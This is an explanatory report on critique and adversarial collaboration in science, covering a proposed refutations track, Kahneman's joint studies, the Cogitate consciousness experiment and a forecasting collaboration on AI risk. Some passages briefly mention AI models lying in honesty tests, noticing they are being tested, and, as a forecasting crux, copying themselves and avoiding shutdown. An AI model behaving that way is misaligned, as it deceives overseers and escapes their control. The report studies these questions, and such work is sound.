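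One of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples concerns alignment directly. In a well-known paper on training models from human feedback, OpenAI researchers gave a formula for how far a model's answers shift when it writes several and a scoring system picks the best. Later studies used the formula to examine what happens when a model is optimised too hard against such a score. The formula turned out to give only a loose upper limit. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had rechecked those studies with the correct value.

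They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, because little systematic evidence exists. Their own experience also shaped their choice of cases. Three of the five disputes they describe at most length involve critiques by members of their own team. Those critiques may still be right, but the researchers they criticized might describe the disputes differently.

Reviewers would judge submissions to the track by four criteria:

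- Rigour: the evidence is strong enough for reviewers to check independently.
- Substance: the critique addresses a central claim, method or assumption, and not a minor slip or a missing credit.
- Constructiveness: it aims to correct the record and discusses the research, not the people.
- Significance: the criticised work is influential, and the critique changes what the field believes.

The track would accept failed reproductions as well as critiques of results that reproduce but depend on an unrealistic assumption. For example, several papers predicted that AI models would degrade as they trained on the output of earlier models. Critics showed that the predicted collapse largely disappeared when real data stayed in the training set.

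However, the significance criterion would worsen the selection problem. A team that spends months checking a famous paper and finds it sound has changed nobody's beliefs, so its study would score badly. Accepting studies based on their design, before anyone knows the result, would reduce this bias.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the track could attract petty or hostile submissions, including coordinated campaigns against highly cited authors, and that a refutation can itself be wrong. One team reported that a defence against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) wasn't robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. The proposed safeguards resemble sending drafts in advance and allowing a formal reply. Reviewers would check that the original authors knew of the objections and had a chance to respond, and those authors would probably take part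 in the review. The proposal doesn't specify how much say they would have, which is also what psychologists disagreed about in Kahneman's rule.

Some critiques already appear in the main conference programme, and a few have won awards. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a separate track is still needed because reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized or connected to it. As a precedent, they cite the NeurIPS track for data sets and benchmarks, which the main programme had also undervalued. They also expect a prestigious venue and a formal link to the original paper to make critiques more visible. Prestige alone may not be enough, since Chen and colleagues found that critical letters in leading journals had little effect. The link is more promising because it would reach people reading the original paper.

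As a worked example, the team released a separate critique of a paper by Nguyen and colleagues that ICLR, another major conference, had chosen for an oral presentation in 2025. They ran further experiments with the paper's code, re-examined its evidence, and concluded that it didn't support the central claim. The example shows what a submission might contain but doesn't test the review process, in which Nguyen's team would have had a formal role.

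The track would also miss much of what AI labs publish about safety, because the proposal covers only research that appeared at machine learning conferences. Anthropic's 2024 posts on sparse autoencoders and the two labs' 2025 reports on each other's models came out on company websites. To include critiques of these, a conference would have to accept critiques of influential work published anywhere, and persuade a company that never submitted the work to take part in the review.

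## Kahneman's adversarial collaborations and what participants say of the method

An adversarial collaboration requires more of both sides than a conference track for refutations, because critics and the original authors have to do the research together. In the conference track, critics would do their own research and the original authors would respond to it. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman presented the method as an alternative to "angry science", the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. Hardly anyone concedes a point in such exchanges, and critics often caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed.

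The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez tried joint research in 1988, before Kahneman named the method. Latham had found that people work about as hard towards an assigned goal as towards one they helped to set. Erez had found that helping to set the goal made a difference. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how they went through each other's studies with a mediator, Edwin Locke, looking for differences that could explain the conflict.

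They found several differences in procedure, including details that published method sections sometimes omit. Latham's experimenters had presented assigned goals in a friendly, supportive way, while Erez's had simply stated them. After four jointly designed experiments, Latham and Erez concluded that this was the main reason for their conflicting results. A goal that the experimenter "sold" to people worked as well as one they had helped to set. Some disagreement remained, so Latham, Erez and Locke each added their own closing comments. The paper also disclosed mistakes the experimenters had made.

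Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented adversarial collaboration as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Locke told them the method was good but not new, and they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

### The procedure

Mellers and colleagues published a protocol based partly on what had gone badly in their own project. Matzke, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Horizontal Eye Movements on Free Recall*, added public preregistration. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that helps opposing researchers work together, also asks each side to describe the other's position fairly. Together, their advice gives the following steps:

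1. State the disagreement. Each side describes the other's view until the people who hold it accept the description.
2. Write down predictions. Each side records what it expects, which results would change its mind at least a little, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect.
3. Agree on a design that both sides accept as a fair test. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study should include a replication of it.
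4. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust, ideally before the negotiations over the design begin.
5. Preregister the design and the analysis.
6. Agree to publish whatever the result, with everyone as an author.
7. Run the study, then let each side propose one more experiment.
8. Write the agreed conclusions together. Where the sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, to a length fixed in advance.

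The seventh step exists because people are good at explaining away results they dislike. Early in their careers together, Kahneman and his wife, Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman designed experiments, and Treisman agreed that the results he expected would contradict her theory. He got those results, but within minutes she had an explanation that saved the theory. When she designed a test of his view, he explained away the results too.

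People struggle to foresee how their theory could accommodate an unwelcome result, but find it much easier once they have the result. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Written predictions therefore can't force anyone to concede, but they let readers see which side had to add an explanation afterwards. Under the protocol, both sides should assume that the first study will be inconclusive.

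Mellers and colleagues recommend that the arbiter control the data, keep the record of predictions, settle disputes over later experiments and have the casting vote on where to publish. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other side and report what happened.

Arbiters also have to manage people. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) includes accounts from three arbiters, who described pausing heated meetings, negotiating with the two sides in separate email threads, and pushing busy researchers to meet deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which condition was which, to avoid favouring either side.

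Matzke and colleagues used preregistration in their own project, which tested whether moving the eyes from side to side for 30 seconds improves memory, as some studies had found. Two researchers who believed this and three who doubted it agreed on an experiment. People studied a list of words, then moved their eyes horizontally, moved them vertically or looked at a fixed point before recalling the words. The two sides posted the full plan online before testing anyone, including a rule for when to stop collecting data. They also added a task with a well-established result, so that nobody could blame a failure to find the effect on a badly run laboratory.

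As the sceptics had predicted, horizontal eye movements didn't improve recall. The two sides then disagreed about the earlier studies. The sceptics suspected questionable research practices, while the believers argued from the pattern of published results that selective reporting couldn't be the whole explanation. An outside critic, who wasn't bound by the adversaries' agreement, also objected to the new study's statistics. In the full title of *Bayesian Statistics in Small Samples* (2015), the critic complained of "prejudice in favor of the null hypothesis", the assumption that there is no effect.

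### The Linda problem

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman worked on a puzzle about a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and was concerned with social justice as a student. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the mistake a conjunction error and argued that people judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

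Ralph Hertwig thought these errors should disappear when people estimate how many women like Linda fit a description, instead of judging a probability. When errors still appeared, Hertwig blamed the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, so "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone who is either. In Hertwig's own experiment, groups of 30 students estimated how many of 1,000 such women fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

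Kahneman accepted that "and" is ambiguous but doubted that people had misread it. He and Hertwig agreed to test an awkward but clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that the error would vanish with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. They designed three experiments together, and Mellers collected the data. Different people judged each phrase, so an error shows up as a higher average for a combined category than for bank tellers alone. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women.

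| Phrase | Experiment 1: one unrelated category as well | Experiment 2: nothing else to judge | Experiment 3: five unrelated categories, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

Groups averaged 108 people in Experiment 1, 96 in Experiment 2 and 40 in Experiment 3. Kahneman's prediction for "and are" held in Experiments 1 and 3, and Hertwig's held in Experiment 2, which he had proposed after seeing the first results. Neither they nor Mellers had expected the unrelated categories to matter so much. A parallel story about a man called James produced no errors in Experiment 1 but did in the later experiments.

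Both sides agreed that the extra categories made people compare, and that comparing made errors more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected", because the clear phrase did no better than the ambiguous one in two of three experiments. On this view, people who judged only one phrase thought about it more carefully and noticed what "and are" implied.

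Hertwig replied that ambiguity explained Experiment 2 well and might still have a subtler effect in the others. The extra categories in Experiment 3 had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the estimate for "and are". A researcher could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask about.

Both interpretations fit the data, partly because the dispute was about how people understood a phrase and the researchers didn't ask them in any of the experiments. Kahneman suggested using a diagram to ask them in a later study. Still, Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the errors, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes don't judge by resemblance.

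Kahneman recalled that the work was sometimes unpleasant because both men wanted to win and didn't fully trust each other. They also argued about exactly what they had predicted, which is why the protocol requires the arbiter to write down their predictions. They have been on cordial terms since.

### Income and happiness

A later collaboration came closer to a resolution. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no plateau. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain, and the slope was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

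In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers looked for an explanation that fitted both findings, with Mellers again acting as the neutral party. The 2010 study had used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey in which Americans answered yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. Killingsworth had about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who rated how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good" when prompted by their phones at random moments.

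Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that the phone data were the better measure and that both findings were valid, which meant the plateau should appear somewhere in the phone data. They suspected that it applied only to an unhappy minority. The 2010 study put the start of the plateau at $90,000 at most, or about $97,000 after adjusting for inflation, so they compared incomes below and above $100,000.

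They used quantile regression, which estimates how a given percentile of happiness, rather than the average, changes with income. The 15th percentile, for example, is the level of happiness that 15% of people at a given income fall below. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with log income at several percentiles.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
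| 5th | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against income was 82% lower above $100,000 than below it, but at the 30th percentile it was only 9% lower. Happiness therefore plateaued only for roughly the least happy fifth of people. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money can't relieve the miseries that remain at higher incomes, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which the researchers hadn't expected.

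Each earlier analysis went wrong for a different reason. At high incomes, the average Gallup score for positive feelings was 89% of the maximum, so the Gallup questions didn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test that most healthy people pass, which measures dementia but not intelligence. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness but called it happiness, and so applied a finding about unhappy people to everyone.

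Killingsworth had looked only at averages. This works if more income shifts everyone's happiness by the same amount, but as income rose, happiness levelled off among the least happy people and accelerated among the happiest. The two effects partly cancelled out, so the average followed a straight line.

This dispute ended better than most, since the paper identifies the mistake in each earlier study and has an author from each. But Deaton took no part, and the paper says readers should not assume that he agrees. The project also departed from the full procedure, because it used data that Killingsworth had already collected and he did the analysis. The evidence for the plateau among unhappy people is strong (*p* = 0.0002), but the evidence for the acceleration among happy people is weaker (*p* = 0.023). The team compared slopes at five ranks, and a common correction for five comparisons would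 require a value below 0.01. A new sample would be a better test of both findings.

The effects are also small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Killingsworth and colleagues say they were also lucky that the two data sets matched more closely than social scientists can usually expect.

Kahneman and Killingsworth could resolve their dispute because they accepted the same data and disagreed only about a pattern in it. Some disputes between AI labs are similar, such as when two graders score the same transcripts differently. A dispute about whether a model understood that it was being tested is more like the dispute over the Linda problem.

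### What participants reported

Isch and colleagues asked people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether the effort was worth it. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects answered, most in a written survey and the rest in interviews. Isch's team then sorted the answers into categories.

When asked whether "either of you" had shifted, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Because the question covered both sides, the 34% doesn't show how many participants changed their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough.

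Many participants said that the results favoured their own side, and none said that they favoured the opponent. Perhaps people who had done well were more willing to answer. If not, some participants were probably misjudging their own results, despite having agreed in advance that the test was fair. The arbiters offered the kinder explanation that, in their experience, both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand and each turned out to be right in some circumstances.

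Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long. When asked about personal conflict, they most commonly reported none. Most rated the result better than their usual work, and nobody rated it worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions, such as having the right opponent. One participant who had also tried the usual exchange of article, comment and reply found that exchange "much more confrontational, much less constructive".

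These answers come only from people who finished their projects. Isch and colleagues knew of one project whose members had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody from an abandoned project replied. Other failed projects probably left no public record. Two-thirds of the people contacted didn't answer. Of those who did, 93% were willing to repeat the experience, but the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 31% to 98%, depending on what the 58 who didn't answer would have said.

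The ratings of quality are also self-reports. People who have worked unusually hard on a paper may overrate it, and Isch and colleagues didn't assess the papers. Tetlock and Clark had already advocated the method in print, so they had a stake in a favourable result, though they state these limits clearly. They suggest measuring participants' beliefs before and after a project and using more objective measures of quality.

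Kahneman expected few people to change their minds and didn't consider this a failure. Researchers tend to choose experiments that are likely to support their own theory, while an opponent pushes for ones that could undermine it. Other researchers can then see which theory needs more and more ad hoc explanations, even if its author can't. This defence is plausible, but it depends on those other researchers reading the joint paper and adjusting their views, and the survey didn't include them.

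### Effects on error rates

Nobody has shown that adversarial collaborations produce fewer errors than ordinary studies. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025), written by advocates of the method, calls the method's promise "still largely theoretical" and proposes reviews to test whether its results are more valid and reliable.

One replication gives a small piece of direct evidence that an arbiter and two determined opponents didn't make every result in the 2001 paper reliable. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the Linda study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The error appeared again for Linda, but not this time for the story about James. They also found no support for Hertwig's explanation that "and" was ambiguous. FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

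The method could reduce errors in several ways. Latham and Erez found a difference in instructions that a critic working from the published papers might have missed. Arbiters in the survey said that each team, working alone, would have made choices that led to confident, contradictory conclusions, and that working with opponents made the conclusions more cautious. Cautious claims are less likely to be wrong but may also be less informative, so a lower error rate alone wouldn't prove that the research was better.

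A proper test would compare the replication rate of adversarial collaborations with that of ordinary papers on similarly disputed questions. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found that about half of the papers it tested replicated. If the rate for adversarial collaborations were 75%, researchers would need to replicate about 55 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate were 60%, they would need almost 400 of each.

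There are too few adversarial collaborations to detect anything but a very large improvement from the method, even if all of them were published and replicated. Isch and colleagues list 17 published or nearly finished projects, going back to 1988. The Adversarial Collaboration Project has several more under way, on topics such as implicit bias and political bias in psychology. Other researchers have applied the method to theories of consciousness and to forecasts of the risk from AI.

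## Two theories of consciousness put to a joint test

Kahneman's collaborations each involved a handful of people. The Cogitate Consortium tried the method on two well-known rival theories of consciousness, with dozens of scientists and money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Planning began at a meeting in Seattle in 2018. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the main results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

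Until then, researchers had mostly tested each theory separately, and the methods they chose often determined which theory their results supported. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who advocates one of the two theories, admitted this bias in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Adversarial Collaboration featuring Lucia Melloni, Christof Koch & Daniel Kahneman (video)* (2024): "When it comes to our own theories we look for confirmation."

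### What the theories predict

Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory. They hold that the brain processes a great deal unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious through "ignition", when a network of widely separated regions, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies and broadcasts it. A steady image needs no further broadcast, so the network can go quiet until the image disappears, when it should ignite again.

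Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues developed integrated information theory (IIT). They start from features that they think every experience has, such as unity, and ask what a physical system would need in order to have them. They identify an experience with a pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, and use a number called phi to measure how far that pattern exceeds what the parts would do separately. They expect phi to be highest towards the back of the human brain. Activity there should last as long as the experience does because, under IIT, the two are the same thing.

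### Keeping the theorists away from the data

Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the project as neutral researchers and designed the experiments with the theorists. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The theorists endorsed the predictions in advance, and laboratories with no commitment to either theory were to collect the data.

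Participants watched faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. Participants looked out for two particular images, such as one face and one object. On most trials they saw an image clearly but had nothing to report, which helped separate the brain activity involved in seeing from the activity involved in doing the task. A second experiment uses a video game to compare images that players notice with images they miss, but the *Nature* paper covers only the first experiment.

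The researchers tested 256 people with three methods that make up for each other's weaknesses. Functional MRI (120 people) tracks blood flow and is better at locating brain activity than timing it. Magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 people), records the brain's magnetic fields and is better at timing activity than locating it. Electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients located and timed activity well, but only where the patients' doctors had placed them.

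Two or three laboratories used each method. With MRI and MEG, the teams refined their analysis on a third of the usable data, added the final version to the preregistration, and ran it on the rest. The theorists got the full results at a consortium meeting in Paris along with everyone else.

The separation was incomplete. The paper's page on the project's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of IIT and a leader of the Wisconsin site that recorded from electrodes. Boly and Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos were also two of the project's four methodological advisers, and both helped write the theorists' responses to the results. None of this shows that anyone influenced a finding, and the electrode data went against IIT on one of its main predictions. But the statement that theorists had no part in collecting or analysing data, taken alone, overstates the separation.

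The electrode data also lacked one safeguard, a separate sample for refining the analysis, because patients with implanted electrodes are rare. The consortium had planned for 50 of these patients but recruited 34, and several of the most important results depend on their data.

### The results

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Predicted: best at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding the front. Found. | Predicted: in the prefrontal cortex. Found for the type of image, but hardly at all for its orientation. |
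| How long does the activity last? | Predicted: as long as the image. Found for the type of image, but not for its orientation. | Predicted: a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. Only the first found. |
| Which regions synchronise? | Predicted: regions at the back, throughout the experience. Not found. | Predicted: the prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly. Found only with an exploratory measure. |

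For the first question, the researchers trained classifiers to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object. With electrode data, accuracy was more than 95% at the back of the brain and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. Activity at the back also revealed which way a face was pointing, but prefrontal electrode and MRI data did not. Prefrontal MEG data gave 35% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and even that signal may have leaked from the back. Workspace theory needed both type and orientation to be detectable in the prefrontal cortex, so this was at best a very weak pass. IIT's success counted for less because its proponents had classed the prediction as non-critical in advance.

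The second question produced the clearest failure. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found such pairs at 10 electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect them. A looser search found two bursts at one prefrontal electrode, but they came earlier than the theory predicted. Since participants could plainly see the image replaced by a blank screen, workspace theorists have to explain how they became conscious of the change.

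IIT met the agreed criterion on duration, but the criterion was lenient. It required sustained information about only one feature of the image, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even when the face stayed on screen. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was shown. The MEG data supported neither theory on this question.

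Neither theory passed the third test with the preregistered measure of synchrony. The researchers then tried another measure, based on changes in signal strength, and found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas at about the time workspace theory predicted. Without preregistration, a supporter of workspace theory could have reported only this second measure. IIT still failed, because it predicted sustained links at the back of the brain and the links there were brief. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for IIT, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so this result is weaker evidence against IIT than the missing second burst is against workspace theory.

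Ferrante and colleagues named no winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. One commentary, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, written after the first public presentation of the results, concluded that workspace theory had done worse. The *Nature* paper gave the neutral researchers' interpretation in the article and each side's response in the supplement. This guaranteed both sides a formal reply, but fewer people read supplements than articles. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the proponents of workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data.

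### The pseudoscience letter

The consortium presented its results at a conference in New York in June 2023 and submitted the paper to *Nature*. The New York Times (2025) describes what followed. One reviewer, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, wrote in July that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau posted the review online in August, then helped write an open letter that 124 experts signed. In the letter, which appeared in September, the signatories called IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious, and that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims.

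Lau, who pioneered a different theory of consciousness, had a stake in the dispute. Ferrante and colleagues argue that the shortage of visual detail in the prefrontal cortex also counts against some "higher-order" theories, and cite a paper Lau co-wrote as an example. This doesn't make Lau's objections wrong, but the consortium had tried to keep theorists away from the data, and the journal then asked a rival theorist to judge the paper. The consortium has since published all the reviews, so readers can assess the objections themselves.

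The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The critics argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025) that nobody could test IIT's core claims even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied that the open letter "had much fervor and little fact", and accused the critics of attempting damage control. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) tried to draw constructive lessons in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*. In June, Snyder, Cheng and colleagues (2025) continued the argument in a letter in *Nature*, *Adversarial collaborations: all theories must be subject to critical evaluation*.

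The journals gave both sides space to answer each other, but the exchange resembled the "angry science" that Kahneman had hoped to replace. An agreement between two camps doesn't bind anyone else, so Lau, who had not helped design the study, was free to reject its premises, like the outside critic of the eye-movement experiment. The letter also concerned claims that the experiment hadn't tested, so even perfect results for IIT could not have answered it. Other scientists had attacked IIT harshly before the letter, so the project may have prompted another round of an old quarrel rather than caused it.

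### Did anyone change their mind?

The project produced a better scientific record than the quarrel suggests. Anyone can download the data, and each theory now has failed predictions that its own leaders had endorsed. But nobody has measured whether the project reduced the error rate in consciousness research, and one study could not show that it did.

The field shows little sign of having narrowed its list of theories. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* mentions a 2022 review of 22 brain-based theories and a broader 2024 count of more than 200. Lau told The New York Times that the new challenges did not seem to have affected the two theories. Highfield's *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (2026) reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in *Neuron* in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness had not proved their worth. The Transmitter's *Revisiting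 the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) describes the field as at an "impasse".

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who praised the study, said the best one could hope for was that other people might change their minds. A survey of other neuroscientists before and after the results came out could have tested this. Published arguments come mostly from people with strong opinions, who are the least likely to change them.

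### Predictions that don't bind a theory

The main criticism of the project is that both theories could survive any result. Each theory combines a core claim with a proposal about how the brain implements it. The core claim of workspace theory is that consciousness is the broadcasting of information, and the core claim of IIT is that it is integrated information. The experiment tested proposals about where and when this happens in the brain. If a prediction fails, theorists can change the proposal and keep the core claim, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged.

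The protocol had already left room for this. Melloni and colleagues called IIT's prediction about location "auxiliary" and said consciousness was primarily, though possibly not exclusively, located in the region at the back of the brain. One passage predicted prefrontal ignition at the start of an image and "possibly" at the end, although the final criteria required both. Workspace theory also includes parietal and other regions, but the consortium focused on the prefrontal cortex because the theories disagreed most about it. Dehaene's side could therefore look for the missing second burst elsewhere in the network.

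A failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory's core more when the core is more closely tied to the prediction. In an invented example, a neutral reader gives the core a 50% chance of being true. The prediction succeeds 90% of the time if the core and the proposal about the brain are both true, and 30% of the time otherwise. The table shows the reader's confidence in the core after the test, for different probabilities that the proposal is true if the core is.

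| | Proposal 90% likely | Proposal 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 50% |
| After a success | 74% | 62% |
| After a failure | 19% | 43% |

A failed prediction nearly refutes a theory's core if the two are strongly linked, but hardly matters if the link is weak. Theorists who call the link weak after a failure should accept that a success would also have been weak evidence for their theory. Others could hold them to this if they had to publish a number for the link's strength before the test. The consortium ranked the predictions by how central they were, but it had no formal method for combining the results and said the field urgently needed one.

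Joel Snyder, one of the critics, also argued in The New York Times that other theories could have produced the same predictions. This weakens the evidence from successful predictions more than the evidence from failed ones. Many theories predict visual information at the back of the brain, so finding it there does little to support IIT in particular. Ferrante and colleagues accept that some predictions are shared, but consider IIT's failed prediction about synchrony more distinctive.

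They defend the project by arguing that the cores are difficult to test directly, but that current methods can test the proposals about the brain. They also chose clearly visible images and several recording methods so that nobody could easily blame a failure on a weak signal. Melloni said in the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* that the aim was to raise the standard of testing, not to pick a winner. That aim is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it is more modest than the hope, stated in the 2023 protocol, of "decisive evidence" for or against the theories.

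AI labs could explain away a failed test in the same way. If a lab claims that a training method makes its models honest, and a rival catches them lying in a test, the lab can reply that the test measured something other than honesty. Agreeing on the test beforehand won't prevent this unless the lab also says which result would make it withdraw the claim. The labs would also have to work much faster than Cogitate did, since they would probably replace the models long before a seven-year study ended.

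Later collaborations on consciousness have tried to fix some of these problems. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Another consortium, Intrepid, has designed an experiment to test a more unusual claim of IIT, that differences in the connections between neurons should distort a person's sense of space even where the neurons are inactive. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes how the team will look for this distortion around the blind spot, the small gap in each eye's field of view. The consortium will use a Bayesian method to combine the results with those of its other experiments and calculate how far the evidence favours each theory, based on predictions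 the theorists registered beforehand.

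## Adversarial collaboration on the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Researchers can run experiments on consciousness, but nobody can test this question in advance. Participants gave a probability at the start and another at the end, which records changes of mind better than the recollections Isch and colleagues collected from people in other projects.

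### Two months of argument

In FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports a follow-up designed partly to check this.

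FRI recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament and 11 people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the worried group. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The answers were usually due by 2030. FRI staff moderated about 35 of the calls.

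| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two domain experts | AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After two months, every sceptic still gave such a catastrophe a lower probability than anyone in the other group did.

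Even the fall from 25% to 20% may have had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT‑4. Without a comparison group that followed the same news but skipped the discussions, nobody can separate the two effects.

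Rosenberg and colleagues also asked everyone to list the best arguments on both sides, and judged the summaries good enough that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main cause of the dispute. But the summaries didn't fully match. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which was missing from the sceptics' version of that list. The evidence on misunderstanding is only moderate, because the researchers hadn't asked participants whether they felt the other side understood them.

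### How to score a crux

A good crux is a question whose answer should bring two people's estimates of the risk closer together. To score a crux, the researchers needed each person's current estimate of the risk, their estimates if the answer is yes and if it is no, and how likely they think a yes is.

The best-scoring crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The table shows the forecasts of two participants, Blake and Yael (both aliases), the pair with the median score on this question among all 121 possible pairs.

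| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers combined the two chances of a yes by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then:

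0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

Learning the answer should therefore narrow the gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, 5.35% or 1.2 points, because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

If the answer were yes, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Their disagreement is expected to narrow only because the answer is more likely to be no, which would reassure Yael.

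The expected gap also depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, it stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's current estimate is already an average over the two answers. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. Measured in percentage points, then, a crux like this one can be expected to narrow a gap only if the two people disagree about how likely a yes is.

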